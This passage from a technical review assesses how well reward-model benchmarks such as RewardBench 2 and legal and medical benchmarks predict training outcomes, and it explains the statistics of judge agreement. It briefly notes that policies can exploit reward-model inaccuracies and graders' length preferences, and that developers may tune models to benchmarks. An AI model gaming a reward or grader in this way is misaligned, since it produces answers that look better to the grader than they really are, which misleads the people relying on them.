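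In mathematics, the starting model mattered most, and the choice of dataset had no consistent effect. With both datasets, the small Qwen model scored 10 points above a Llama model of similar size and slightly above one ten times larger, though the second lead could be chance, since the domain has only 183 prompts. Qwen's instruction-tuned models are strong at mathematics, and the reward models built on them seem to inherit that strength.

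Factuality followed a different pattern. Replacing the Skywork data with the Tulu data raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama reward model's score by 13 points, and using the larger starting model also raised scores. A reward model apparently needs both knowledge in its starting model and preference data that favours accurate answers. The same may be true for specialist facts, but this experiment did not test them.

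The starting model also affects which answers a reward model scores highly. In a test using 977 prompts and answers from eight language models, reward models ranked the output of their own starting model, or of its close relatives, somewhat higher than other reward models did. A benchmark with answers from only one language model could therefore favour reward models built on that model. RewardBench 2 uses answers from 20 language models.

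### Does a higher score lead to better answers?

Malik and colleagues tested whether RewardBench 2 scores predict how well reward models perform in use, starting with best-of-N sampling. They used an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model to generate 16 answers per prompt, with prompts from seven tests covering mathematics, code, general knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. For each prompt, they then selected the answer that each of 113 reward models scored highest. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and the average quality of the selected answers was 0.87, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Scores in the factuality domain were the most closely related to the results.

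A correlation of 0.87 is strong, but the 113 reward models ranged widely in quality, which makes the correlation higher than it would be among the few models a developer would seriously consider. The team also used a fairly weak language model to write the answers, because when they tried stronger ones, too many of the 16 answers were correct for the choice of reward model to make much difference. The correlation may not hold for stronger language models.

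The results for reinforcement learning were much less encouraging. The team trained the same Tulu 3 model against 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. A version of Tulu 3 trained with DPO on similar data scored 60.3. Some of the runs are shown below.

| Reward model's starting point | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best of 16 | After PPO |
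|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu and Skywork | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, labels flipped | 42.0 | 49.8 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Tulu, labels flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu and Skywork | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |

RewardBench 2 identified the reward models that the team had deliberately spoiled with flipped labels. Among better reward models, its scores predicted little about how well the trained policy would perform. Nine reward models shared the policy's lineage and had trained on suitable prompts. Their RewardBench 2 scores ranged from 49.8 to 68.7, but the policies trained with them all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The best policy came from a reward model that scored only 55.6.

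Of the 17 reward models, the one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, selected the best answers in best-of-16 sampling but hardly improved the policy in PPO. It started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which differs from Tulu 3 only in the training after their shared pretrained base, so the mismatch was fairly small. The two other reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct also did poorly in PPO, reaching 55.8 and 56.4. So did reward models that started from Tulu 3 but had trained only on Skywork's prompts, which differ from those in the PPO runs. Weakening the KL penalty did not close the gap.

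This may be partly because best-of-16 sampling keeps to answers that the starting policy already gives, while reinforcement learning can move the policy towards answers that the reward model scores inaccurately. The experiment does not establish the cause, and it covers only one 8-billion-parameter policy. The team also reported the best checkpoint from each run, which would hide any later fall in quality, so the results are little help in judging how well each reward model withstands overoptimisation. Malik and colleagues recommend that developers apply a high-scoring reward model's training recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the top model from the leaderboard.

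Other benchmarks had the same problem. The Llama-based reward models also scored highest of the 17 on the original RewardBench, at 88.6 to 89.3, and did well on average on RM-Bench. Across the 17, scores on the two versions of RewardBench correlated at 0.97, partly because of the spoiled models. The two versions agreed less on models from other developers. Malik and colleagues take this as a possible sign that developers had tuned their models to the original.

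### User votes and the spread of scores

*Preference Proxy Evaluations* comes from LMArena, which runs a website where people compare two chatbots' answers and vote for one. The paper argues that labels from a language model introduce bias even when people check them, and that deliberately altered answers do not resemble those a reward model sees during training. One part of its benchmark therefore uses real users' votes. The other uses correct and incorrect answers to five existing tests, in subjects such as mathematics, code and graduate-level science.

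Some models rank differently on the user votes. On the original RewardBench, INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B scored 95.1 and GPT-4o 86.7, according to Liu and colleagues. On the votes, INF-ORM scored 64.2 and GPT-4o 67.7. Scores should be lower on the votes because voters disagree with one another. But voters can also favour answers whose errors they miss, which RewardBench was designed to avoid. Malik and colleagues also object that the part with correct answers reuses prompts from tests that developers use to evaluate the trained policy, so a reward model that has seen those prompts could look more useful than it is.

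Accuracy also doesn't measure how widely a reward model spreads its scores, which Razin and colleagues proved affects how fast a policy learns. Suppose two reward models rank a policy's answers identically, and so would get the same RewardBench score, but one separates the answers by whole points and the other by hundredths of a point. The second model's scores have a variance 10,000 times smaller, so under their cube-root rule the minimum training time is about 22 times longer.

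The variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. A reward model may clearly separate one policy's answers but barely distinguish another's, which may be one reason for the poor PPO results with Llama-based reward models. The Ties domain measures gaps between scores, but only on 102 fixed questions with answers chosen in advance. To check the variance for a particular training run, a developer has to sample answers from that run's policy and score them.

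### No section for law, medicine or finance

Neither version of RewardBench has a section on law, medicine or finance. Some of the real users' questions in RewardBench 2 may well touch on these subjects, but the benchmark does not report a separate score for them. The seven tests in the best-of-N experiment do not measure professional advice either. One of the tests behind Preference Proxy Evaluations, MMLU, includes exam questions on law and medicine, but choosing the right option is a much narrower task than judging a full answer to a client or patient.

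Factuality is the closest available domain, and its labels come from language models. The team asked various models for answers, sometimes telling them to include subtle errors. GPT-4o labelled each answer accurate or inaccurate, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet then picked the most accurate of four answers. The team dropped the examples on which the two models disagreed, about 30% of the total. People checked only a sample of the rest.

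Keeping only the answers on which two judges agree removes many random mistakes. If each judge mislabelled 10% of answers independently, both would be wrong on 1% of them, or about 1.2% of those on which they agreed. Mistakes that the judges share would remain. If both have learned the same outdated rule of law or wrong drug interaction, the benchmark will mark the wrong answer as correct and penalise a reward model that scores the right answer higher. Dropping disagreements may also remove the hardest questions, which are likely to include specialist ones.

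Instructing models to include errors also made the task easier. Reward models scored lower on a trial version containing only unprompted mistakes than on versions with deliberate errors. The final Factuality domain mixes both kinds. A lawyer or doctor reviewing a model's answer mostly has to catch unprompted mistakes, so even a score of 84.6% on Factuality is only indirect evidence that a reward model would detect a wrong filing deadline or an unsafe dose.

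## How well do reward models judge legal answers?

RewardBench has no legal section, but two benchmarks from autumn 2026 test reward models on legal answers. Both are called LegalRewardBench, but they are otherwise unrelated. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reward model can pick the better answer to tasks ranging from reciting a statute to drafting an indictment, mainly under Chinese law. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) uses criminal law from the Australian state of Victoria to test whether a reward model prefers answers based on the supplied documents, and whether it prefers a response that declines to answer when those documents lack the evidence.

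### From a legal task to a preference pair

Huang and colleagues collected tasks from existing benchmarks, past exams and their own data, each with a reference answer. About 30 language models answered the tasks. Except in drafting tasks, the models had to set out their analysis before the final answer, because a correct conclusion can hide faulty reasoning.

Annotators with legal knowledge wrote a rubric for each task, and an automatic scorer graded the answers out of 100. For most tasks, the scorer was Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, which graded the answers against the rubric. A few tasks used a simple rule instead. When the task is to predict a prison sentence, an answer loses one point for each month it differs from the reference sentence. In one case, a man who ran a clinic without a licence received 16 months, so a prediction of 18 months scores 98 and one of 30 months scores 86.

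In each pair, the better answer had to score at least 10% higher than the other and rank in the top half. Five master's students in law then spent a total of 560 hours checking the pairs. The team kept a pair only if the student agreed with the automatic label, which left 1,331 pairs.

Some of the differences are small. One exam question asks what an agency should do if a company does not pay a fine of 70,000 yuan. Both answers say the agency should send a written demand, add a daily surcharge and then apply to a court. The chosen answer gives the surcharge as 3% a day, capped at the amount of the fine. The rejected answer is neatly set out in numbered steps, but gives the surcharge only as "a specified proportion".

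This check, like the filtering for RewardBench 2's factuality questions, probably removed disputed cases, so a judge will probably do worse on ordinary legal answers than on this benchmark. The remaining labels are still not certain. In a double-blind check of 5% of the pairs, annotators agreed with each other 79.2% of the time, or 83.9% excluding ties. Agreement ranged from 64.7% on analysis tasks to 96.2% on drafting. For drafting tasks, the annotation guidelines let students read the automatic scorer's reasons, which may have increased agreement.

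Large disagreements are normal in legal grading. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) had three reviewers independently mark each of 45 answers to German law problems, and the highest and lowest marks for an answer differed by an average of 23.9 points out of 100. They also tested whether a GPT-5.4-mini judge, given a rubric and a reference solution, could replace a reviewer. The judge passed against three of the five reviewers on answers that people had written, alone or with AI, but against none on answers that language models had written alone, which are the kind a reward model has to score. Only 15 answers were written by models alone, but all six judges tested did worse on them.

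### Scores on Chinese legal tasks

Huang and colleagues tested general language models, scalar reward models and generative reward models as judges. The general models and generative reward models judged each pair of answers twice, once in each order. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent for some of the models tested.

| Judge | Overall | Knowledge | Understanding | Analysis | Decision | Drafting |
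|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.85 | 91.83 | 81.36 | 87.00 | 87.50 | 82.66 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83.66 | 92.97 | 78.73 | 88.06 | 72.97 | 81.85 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 78.14 | 77.12 | 70.61 | 84.08 | 79.73 | 72.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.69 | 76.47 | 68.86 | 79.97 | 76.86 | 70.56 |
| LegalOne-8B | 74.68 | 83.50 | 65.79 | 80.11 | 73.82 | 54.84 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 70.85 | 68.30 | 64.91 | 75.60 | 75.00 | 63.71 |

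Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 86.85%, which is higher than the rate at which two annotators agreed. The Llama-based Skywork model, which led RewardBench 2's published table with 84.1%, scored only 70.85% on legal answers. This 13-point difference understates the drop, because most of RewardBench 2 requires picking the best of four answers, which is harder than choosing between two. On Nandakishore's pairwise version, an 8-billion-parameter Skywork-Reward-V2 model scored 95.0%, which suggests the drop is about 24 points.

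The legal subject matter may not account for all of that drop. Liu and colleagues trained the Llama and Qwen3 versions of Skywork-Reward-V2 on the same preference pairs. The Llama version leads the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 version by 5.7 points in the RewardBench 2 table from Malik and colleagues, but trails it by 7.3 points on the Chinese legal pairs. Much of this reversal must come from the starting model, most likely because Qwen3 handles Chinese better. *Cheems* (2025), a benchmark of reward models in Chinese, also found much room for improvement on general tasks. A fair test of legal judgement would give the same models the same questions in both Chinese and English, but nobody has yet run one.

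Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general models beat most specially trained reward models, but size also complicates this comparison. Every reward model they tested had 8 billion parameters or fewer, while the leading general models are far larger. Among models of similar size the result reverses, with the Qwen3-based Skywork model scoring 2.5 points above plain Qwen3-8B.

Understanding and drafting were the weakest levels for most judges. Understanding covers tasks such as building a timeline from a case file, summarising a judgment and removing sensitive information. The judge has to check whether an answer has kept what matters in a long text, and knowing the law is of limited help. *Cheems* found a similar weakness in "understanding" on general Chinese instructions, so the problem probably extends beyond law. Drafting prompts are much longer still, averaging 6,356 units of text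 against 235 for knowledge tasks. The benchmark has only 124 drafting pairs, so random variation alone gives Claude's score of 82.66% a margin of error of about 7 points either way.

A bias towards longer answers may also have helped some judges, since chosen answers are a third longer than rejected ones on average, and nearly twice as long at the decision level.

Training a model to do legal work did not make it a better judge overall. LegalOne-8B, a model specialised in law, scored 7 points above Qwen3-8B on knowledge but almost 16 points below it on drafting, where it was close to chance. Reasoning before the verdict also made little difference, raising Claude's accuracy by 0.7 points and Qwen3-4B's by 1.7 but lowering Qwen3-8B's by 0.9.

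### What a reference answer adds

Showing the judge the reference answer produced much larger gains. Huang and colleagues compared five judges with and without it, and also asked each judge to write its own rubric before choosing.

| Judge | Answers only | With reference answer | With self-written rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.85 | 91.81 | 85.99 |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.54 | 88.73 | 80.73 |
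| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.65 | 83.43 | 71.83 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.84 | 86.14 | 78.21 |
| GPT-4o | 74.61 | 79.30 | 75.88 |

With the reference answer, Qwen3-14B nearly matched Claude without it. The gains were often largest at the decision level, where GPT-5.2 rose from 78.89% to 93.92%. These gains are partly built into the test, because the same reference answers helped produce the labels. In the unlicensed clinic case, a judge given the actual sentence of 16 months only has to pick the closer prediction. The result suggests that many errors come from not knowing the right answer, and that judges compare answers fairly well once they know it. But a client's new question rarely comes with a reference answer, so someone has to write one or find the authority it would rest on.

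This kind of grading works well for short questions with an official answer. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a language model's grades with those of human raters on GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes, and the grades agreed for 88.3% of the answers. In nearly all the disagreements, the grading model rejected an answer that people accepted, often because the answer was correct but underspecified. The grading model wrongly accepted only 0.9% of the answers.

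Long legal writing is harder to grade, even with a reference answer. Two of the judges in the table did worse on drafting when they had one. GPT-4o fell from 68.55% to 65.32% and Kimi-K2.5 from 71.77% to 66.53%. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) found a related problem with papers that language models wrote for the entrance exam of Poland's National Board of Appeal. GPT-4o had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, yet it gave every paper a higher mark than the official committee did. The two roughly agreed on style, but GPT-4o overlooked many of the legal and logical weaknesses that the committee identified, though newer judges may be stricter.

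Self-written rubrics gave no consistent benefit, and they lowered Kimi-K2.5's score by almost 9 points. Huang and colleagues suggest that the models wrote general criteria, such as clarity and completeness, while the human rubrics listed the legal points that mattered. For the unpaid fine, the human rubric requires the 3% rate and the cap. A judge must already know that rule to include it in a rubric, so asking for a rubric does not supply the missing knowledge.

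### Choosing among four answers

Huang and colleagues also tested whether judges' scores on the legal pairs predict how useful they are in best-of-N sampling. Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 100 questions, drawn equally from two Chinese legal benchmarks, LawBench and LexEval, and ten judges chose among them. Judges ranked in almost the same order by the quality of the answers they chose as by their scores on the legal pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

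The practical gains were small. Without selection, the answers averaged 51.02 points. Selection by Claude Opus 4.5 raised the average to 54.29, while the Llama-based Skywork-Reward-V2 raised it only to 51.28 and an older Skywork model lowered it slightly. The top three judges were within 0.3 points of one another, too close to rank on 100 questions. LawBench also supplied 182 of the preference pairs, so the two tests are less independent than they appear. Huang and colleagues did not try reinforcement learning, where RewardBench 2 scores had predicted results poorly.

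### Does training on legal preferences help?

If general preference data transfers poorly to law, the obvious remedy is to train on legal preference data. Huang and colleagues built about 39,000 training pairs, 33,000 from exam questions and 6,000 from LegalDelta, an existing legal dataset. For each question, two language models wrote six answers in total, GPT-5.2 scored them against a reference answer, and the researchers paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest. They then trained scalar and generative reward models from two starting points.

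| Judge | Built on Qwen3-8B | Built on Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting, no training | 75.69 | 65.78 |
| Prompting with reference answer | 82.26 | 71.11 |
| Scalar, 6,000 pairs | 68.44 | 73.03 |
| Scalar, 39,000 pairs | 72.95 | 72.58 |
| Generative, 6,000 pairs | 76.15 | 63.82 |
| Generative, 39,000 pairs | 78.96 | 70.81 |

Legal training helped in three of the four cases, and it helped most where the starting model was a weak judge. Training on the 39,000 pairs raised the scalar model built on Qwen2.5-7B by 6.8 points, more than a reference answer did. Both generative models improved with the full dataset, by 3.3 and 5.0 points. The scalar model built on Qwen3-8B ended up 2.7 points below plain prompting. Huang and colleagues describe the gains as "limited and inconsistent", which fits the Qwen3-8B scalar model better than the other three.

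The scalar legal model also differs from the prompted Qwen3-8B in more than its training. The prompted model can reason before it chooses, while the scalar model has to produce a score directly. The Qwen3-based Skywork model is a closer comparison because it is also scalar. It reached 78.14% after training on 26 million general pairs, while the legal model reached 72.95% with less than a six-hundredth as many. The legal model's lower score could reflect too little data as easily as a flaw in legal training itself.

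Cai, Dai and colleagues (2026) had better results with Chinese legal data in *LexReward*. They trained separate scalar models for legal style, legal elements (the parties, facts, statutes and decision) and the chain of reasoning, using pairs built from rubric scores. All three models started from Qwen3-8B, and the one for legal elements used only 2,244 pairs. The answers it chose from those of five language models averaged 66.3 on a set of legal tasks, compared with 68.0 for the Qwen3-based Skywork model's choices and 49.6 for the five language models without selection. The legal models for style and reasoning scored above Skywork by 3.3 and 0.3 points.

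The models also worked as rewards for reinforcement learning. Training against the legal elements model raised a policy's average score on those tasks from 60.6 to 66.7, while a reward that checked only the final answer raised it to 60.9. The gain in legal reasoning was only 0.4 points. Cai and colleagues did not train a policy against the Skywork model, so it is unclear whether legal preference data made a better reward than general data. Merging the three models into one with a single score lowered style accuracy from 81.8% to 69.8% and the reasoning score from 50.5 to 46.8.

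### Grounded answers and abstention

Lawyers usually work from documents, and legal chatbots increasingly do too. In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds passages that seem relevant and a language model answers from them. The search can miss the passage that settles the question, and the model may then write a fluent but unsupported answer. Franzone and colleagues built their benchmark around this failure.

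The researchers started with 100 expert-written questions about Victorian criminal law, each with a reference answer and a supporting passage from a judges' manual. They assembled six sets of passages for each question. Three sets contain the supporting passage and nine distractors. The other three contain ten distractors, none from the same part of the manual as the supporting passage. Four language models answered each question using each of its six sets, giving 2,400 answers. Another language model, GPT-OSS-120B, labelled the answers.

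A fixed rule turns these labels into preferences. If the supporting passage is missing, an answer that abstains beats one that attempts the question. If it is present, the rule applies four tests in order, and the first difference decides:

1. An attempt beats an abstention.
2. An answer that the passages fully support beats one that they do not.
3. A correct conclusion beats an incorrect one.
4. A complete answer beats an incomplete one.

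Removing pairs with no difference left 1,220 of the 3,600 comparisons. The order of the tests affects which answer ranks higher. When the supporting passage is present, even a wrong attempt ranks above an abstention, although a client might be better off with no answer than with a wrong one. An answer that is faithful to the passages but wrong in law also ranks above a correct answer with one unsupported detail.

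The right choice depends on whether to answer at all in 957 of the benchmark's 1,220 pairs, and in 138 of the 156 pairs in the test set. Only four test pairs depend on whether the legal conclusion is correct. A high score is therefore evidence that a judge handles abstention well, but very little evidence that it knows the law.

No lawyer checked the labels, though experts had written the questions and reference answers. When three other language models relabelled everything, 91.7% of the preferences stayed the same and 1.2% reversed. The four models agreed least reliably on whether the passages supported an answer. Franzone and colleagues acknowledge that agreement among models does not replace validation by legal experts.

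### The length artefact

In the original pairs, abstentions average 11 or 12 tokens and attempted answers around 100. This distorts the scores, because Franzone and colleagues use a language model's own probabilities as the reward. The usual score adds up the log-probability of each token:

score = ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T

where T is the number of tokens and p_t is the probability of token t given everything before it. Each term is negative or zero, so longer answers tend to score lower. Suppose that an abstention has 12 tokens with a probability of 0.3 each, and an answer has 94 tokens with a probability of 0.7 each. The abstention scores 12 × ln 0.3 = −14.4 and the answer 94 × ln 0.7 = −33.5, so the abstention wins. Dividing by length gives −1.20 and −0.36, and the answer wins.

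Franzone and colleagues used this average for their legal pairs, but averaging does not remove the length cue from the training data. In about 64% of the pairs with an abstention, the attempted answer was chosen, so a model can score well above chance by preferring the longer answer. The team therefore had Ministral-8B, a small Mistral model, rewrite the short answers as two or three sentences. They then trained the same model with DPO on different combinations of data.

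| Training data | Accuracy on the legal benchmark | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3% | – |
| Original legal pairs | 61.9% | +2.6 |
| General pairs about grounding | 67.6% | +8.3 |
| Original legal and general pairs | 66.0% | +6.7 |
| Length-balanced legal pairs | 81.8% | +22.5 |
| Length-balanced legal and general pairs | 84.9% | +25.6 |

General pairs about grounding, which included no legal data, helped more than the original legal pairs. Part of this skill evidently carries over from other fields, but ordinary preference training does not seem to teach it. On the benchmark that supplied the general pairs, an older Skywork reward model preferred a justified abstention only 2% of the time when the passages lacked the answer.

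The gain of 25.6 points probably overstates what the model learned about law. Besides changing the length of answers, Ministral replaced rejected answers that abstained unnecessarily with confident answers that ignored the passages, so those pairs no longer test whether a judge penalises excessive caution. The test pairs were also rewritten in the same way as the training pairs, so a model could score well by recognising the style of the rewrites. This may be why the trained model got 91.7% on the 156 test pairs, while the combined figures imply about 77% on the other 124 pairs in the evaluation, which the paper doesn't list as rewritten.

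### Transfer to American law

Franzone and colleagues also tested the trained models on US law, without using the rewritten pairs. They used 500 yes-or-no questions about state housing statutes and 117 bar exam questions, each with a supporting passage. The models had to score the correct answer above a wrong one. Ministral-8B improved from 54.2% to 70.4% on the housing questions and from 56.4% to 60.7% on the bar exam. With so few bar exam questions, the second gain could easily be due to chance.

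Much of the housing gain came from correcting a bias towards "Yes". Before training, Ministral-8B preferred "Yes" almost every time, so it got every question right when the answer was "Yes" but only 0.3% right when it was "No". After training, it got 60.7% of the "Yes" questions and 74.2% of the "No" questions right, raising the average of the two from 50.2% to 67.4%. These figures do not quite fit the overall score of 70.4%, so they may come from a different sample of questions. Either way, the model had begun to use the statute to tell the two answers apart, though it now got about two in five "Yes" questions wrong.

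The other models tested improved less. Two Qwen3.5 models, with 9 and 27 billion parameters, gained 2.6 and 2.2 points on housing and less than 1 point on the bar exam. Franzone and colleagues suggest that the skill of checking an answer against a passage transfers between legal systems more readily than legal reasoning does. Their results are consistent with that, but the evidence for substantial transfer comes from one small model on one set of yes-or-no questions.

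## Can reward models, or clinicians' own preferences, identify safe medical answers?

Medicine has better evidence than law on whether models judge answers as professionals do, because several teams have collected many judgements from practising clinicians. Matching those judgements makes a reward model safer only if clinicians tend to choose the safer answer, and researchers have begun to test whether they do.

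### Judging answers about medical images

In *Med-RewardBench*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models as judges of answers about medical images such as scans and tissue slides. The team took questions from five public datasets and kept those that fewer than three of five small models answered correctly. Medical professionals then checked the questions, which left 1,026 cases covering 13 parts of the body. Twelve models wrote answers, and the team randomly picked two for each case. Three general practitioners chose the better answer on six dimensions: accuracy, relevance, comprehensiveness, creativity, responsiveness and overall quality.

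| Judge | Agreement with the doctors |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o1 | 68.9% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 65.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 63.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60.3% |
| MedDr (medical) | 57.8% |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision (medical) | 55.6% |
| Med-Flamingo (medical) | 51.3% |

Guessing would match the doctors half the time, and each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the medical models did little better than guessing. In law, specialist training likewise did not make LegalOne-8B a better judge overall. The models in the table date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may do considerably better.

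It is hard to say how far 68.9% falls short of what is possible, because the benchmark provides little information about how often the doctors agreed. Ding and colleagues checked 84 uncertain cases and report that at least two of the three doctors agreed on every one, but this is bound to happen when three people choose between two options. There is also an error somewhere in the results for GPT-4o, whose overall score is listed as 52.1% although its scores for the 13 body parts average 56.3%.

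The team also trained Qwen2-VL-7B, which had scored 52.2%, to judge better. Fine-tuning raised its score to 57.5%, and DPO raised it to 54.9%, a gain that could be chance. Neither method used doctors' preferences. For DPO, the team labelled a large model's answers as chosen and a small model's as rejected, so the training could teach the judge to recognise the large model's style as easily as good medical answers.

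### Errors inside the reasoning

A model can reach the right diagnosis through faulty reasoning. In one example from *MedPRMBench* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a chain of reasoning includes an invented blood test result, relies on it in later steps and still names the correct tumour. A reward model that scored only the diagnosis would give full marks. A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, so it could in principle catch the invented result.

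To test such models, the team took questions from seven medical datasets and had language models insert errors into correct reasoning. The 14 error types include changing a number, deleting a safety check, ignoring the patient's circumstances and considering too few diagnoses. A group of 86 physicians at major Chinese hospitals reviewed the results. The test set has 6,500 questions, each with one correct and one corrupted chain of reasoning. Together, the chains contain 113,910 labelled steps.

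For 1,000 candidate questions, an additional physician labelled the steps independently. The physicians agreed on 84.7% of steps. Some of that agreement would occur by luck, so researchers often report Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label. Two people who each call half of the steps wrong, entirely at random, will agree half the time. The physicians' kappa was 0.69, which implies chance agreement of about 51%:

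(0.847 − 0.506) / (1 − 0.506) = 0.69

The benchmark's main score, PRMScore, averages how well a model finds wrong steps and how well it recognises correct ones, penalising false alarms in both cases. A model that accepted every step scored 38.5.

| Model | PRMScore | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B trained for the task | 86.6 | 75.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4 | 79.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73.7 | 82.5% |
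| Med-PRM-Reward v1.0 | 56.1 | 83.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 39.0 | 85.7% |

In this selection, the models with the lowest scores caught the most errors. QwQ-32B caught 85.7% of wrong steps by rejecting nearly everything, and it accepted only 15.9% of the correct steps in the same chains. The trained model caught slightly fewer wrong steps than GPT-5.4, so its lead comes entirely from raising fewer false alarms. A hospital that wants a second check for errors might reasonably prefer GPT-5.4, while a developer who wants a steady training signal might prefer the trained model.

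The trained model's success also depended heavily on the kind of error. It detected 97.5% of steps with a quantitative error, but only 68.8% of those with a safety error, 67.2% with a false medical fact and 53.4% with a missing prerequisite. A changed number often conflicts with the case description, whereas noticing a missing step or a plausible but false fact probably takes more medical knowledge.

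Including examples of missed safety checks in the training data raised the share of these errors the model caught by 20.2 points, compared with training on a matched set without them. The overall PRMScore rose by only 0.57 points, so a developer who watched only that score would hardly have noticed the improvement. Without physician review of the training data, the share of wrong steps the model caught was 6.6 points lower, and it raised false alarms in 5.6% of fully correct chains rather than 2.1%.

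Zheng and colleagues then used the trained model to choose among 64 solutions to medical exam questions. Picking the solution it scored highest gave worse results than a majority vote in five of six tests. Weighting the votes by its scores worked better and improved accuracy by 0.2 to 1.1 points. The model was trained on errors made in the same way as those in the test, which may explain why it was less useful on solutions with natural mistakes.

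### Rubrics built from what happened next

Exam questions have known answers, but a hospital doctor has to choose a treatment before anyone knows how the patient will respond. *CLR-voyance* (Nagar, Kaliya-Perumal et al., 2026) used the rest of the patient's stay in place of a known answer. It took records from MIMIC-IV, a large collection of de-identified hospital data, and split each one at a random point, usually near the middle. The policy received only the events before the split.

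A second language model used the whole record to write a question that a doctor could answer from the earlier events, a reference answer that at least one later event supported, and a rubric for that patient. For example, the question might be whether to change the dose of vancomycin, an antibiotic, because of kidney problems. The later record would show whether the medical team changed it. Each criterion in the rubric added points for something useful or subtracted them for something unsafe. A grader marked which criteria the policy's answer met, and the weighted total became the reward.

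The team excluded patients who died or returned to hospital within two years, so that the later records would show care that had gone well. This makes the reference answers more trustworthy, but it doesn't prove that every action in them was right. Patients can recover despite an unnecessary test, and a good treatment their clinicians never tried may earn no points. The exclusion also removes many of the cases that would show which decisions are dangerous.

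Qwen3-8B scored 75.3% on held-out patients before training and 78.0% after reinforcement learning. Merging the trained and original weights raised the score to 84.9%, compared with 77.8% for GPT-5. The grading procedure was the same in training and testing, so some of the gain may come from learning what the grader rewards. The trained model's largest lead over GPT-5 was in completeness, and its answers averaged about 8,300 characters, compared with about 3,000 for GPT-5. On HealthBench, a separate test based on health conversations, training raised the score from 0.364 to 0.415.

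Four physicians compared answers independently of the grader, without knowing which model had written them. Two orthopaedic surgeons judged answers about patients with spinal and other orthopaedic problems, and two family doctors judged answers about patients whose records mentioned obesity or related terms. The surgeons preferred the trained model's answers to GPT-5's in 85.6% of their votes, and the family doctors did so in 48.0%.

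### High agreement with a kappa of zero

Nagar and colleagues then gave the same pairs to five general-purpose or medical language models and compared the models' choices with the physicians' choices where both physicians in a group had agreed.

| Judge | Agreement, spine | Agreement, obesity | Kappa, spine | Kappa, obesity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-27B | 78.4% | 85.0% | −0.03 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-32B | 64.9% | 85.7% | 0.05 | 0.64 |
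| GPT-4.1 | 59.5% | 84.2% | 0.04 | 0.62 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55.4% | 78.2% | 0.03 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5 | 43.2% | 69.2% | 0.02 | 0.40 |

MedGemma agreed with the surgeons on 78.4% of the spine pairs, yet its kappa was slightly below zero. This is possible because the surgeons' choices hardly varied. Of the 79 pairs where they agreed on a winner, they chose the trained model in 78. A judge that always picked the trained model, without reading anything, would match them 98.7% of the time. Chance agreement would also be 98.7%, so its kappa would be zero. A judge that also got the remaining pair right would have a kappa of 1.

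The spine results therefore mostly measure how often a judge chose the trained model's long, exhaustive answers, and give little evidence of whether it can tell a good answer from a bad one. The family doctors' agreed choices were more varied, so the kappas of 0.40 to 0.64 in the obesity group are better evidence of real agreement.

Even those figures come from the easier cases, because the comparison left out every pair on which the two doctors disagreed. The family doctors gave the same verdict only 47% of the time. They agreed on a winner in just 27 of the 108 pairs that compared GPT-5 with the trained model.

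The two surgeons agreed on 78% of comparisons, but their kappa was only 0.03 because both nearly always favoured the same model. The two family doctors had a similarly low kappa, 0.05, because they disagreed with each other. The two pairs would seem equally divided from the kappas alone.

### Different tastes in a good answer

One surgeon attributed the preference for long answers to legal risk, since "missing something is medical negligence". One of the family doctors wanted the answer at the start and thought it unwise to send patients for every possible test when resources were limited. Both views are sensible and suit different kinds of work. A reward model trained on both groups' preferences would average them, as in the earlier example where some labellers want short answers and others want long ones.

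The surgeons also decided quickly, with median times of 13 and 18 seconds per case. A typical pair of answers from the trained model and GPT-5 was about 11,000 characters long, which would take several minutes to read. The surgeons may have spent longer on the first comparison for each patient, and such timings are imprecise, but it seems unlikely that they checked every claim. When they agreed on a choice, they picked the longer answer 98.7% of the time.

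The same physicians also graded the trained model's answers against a rubric, and any claim about safety based on that comparison has to be consistent with those grades. The surgeons strongly preferred the model to its rivals but judged that it met only 55.6% of the accuracy criteria, while the family doctors, who liked it no better than GPT-5, put the figure at 75.8%. The groups saw different patients, and the surgeons had rewritten some criteria, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the surgeons' strong preference for the model clearly didn't mean that they thought its answers were accurate.

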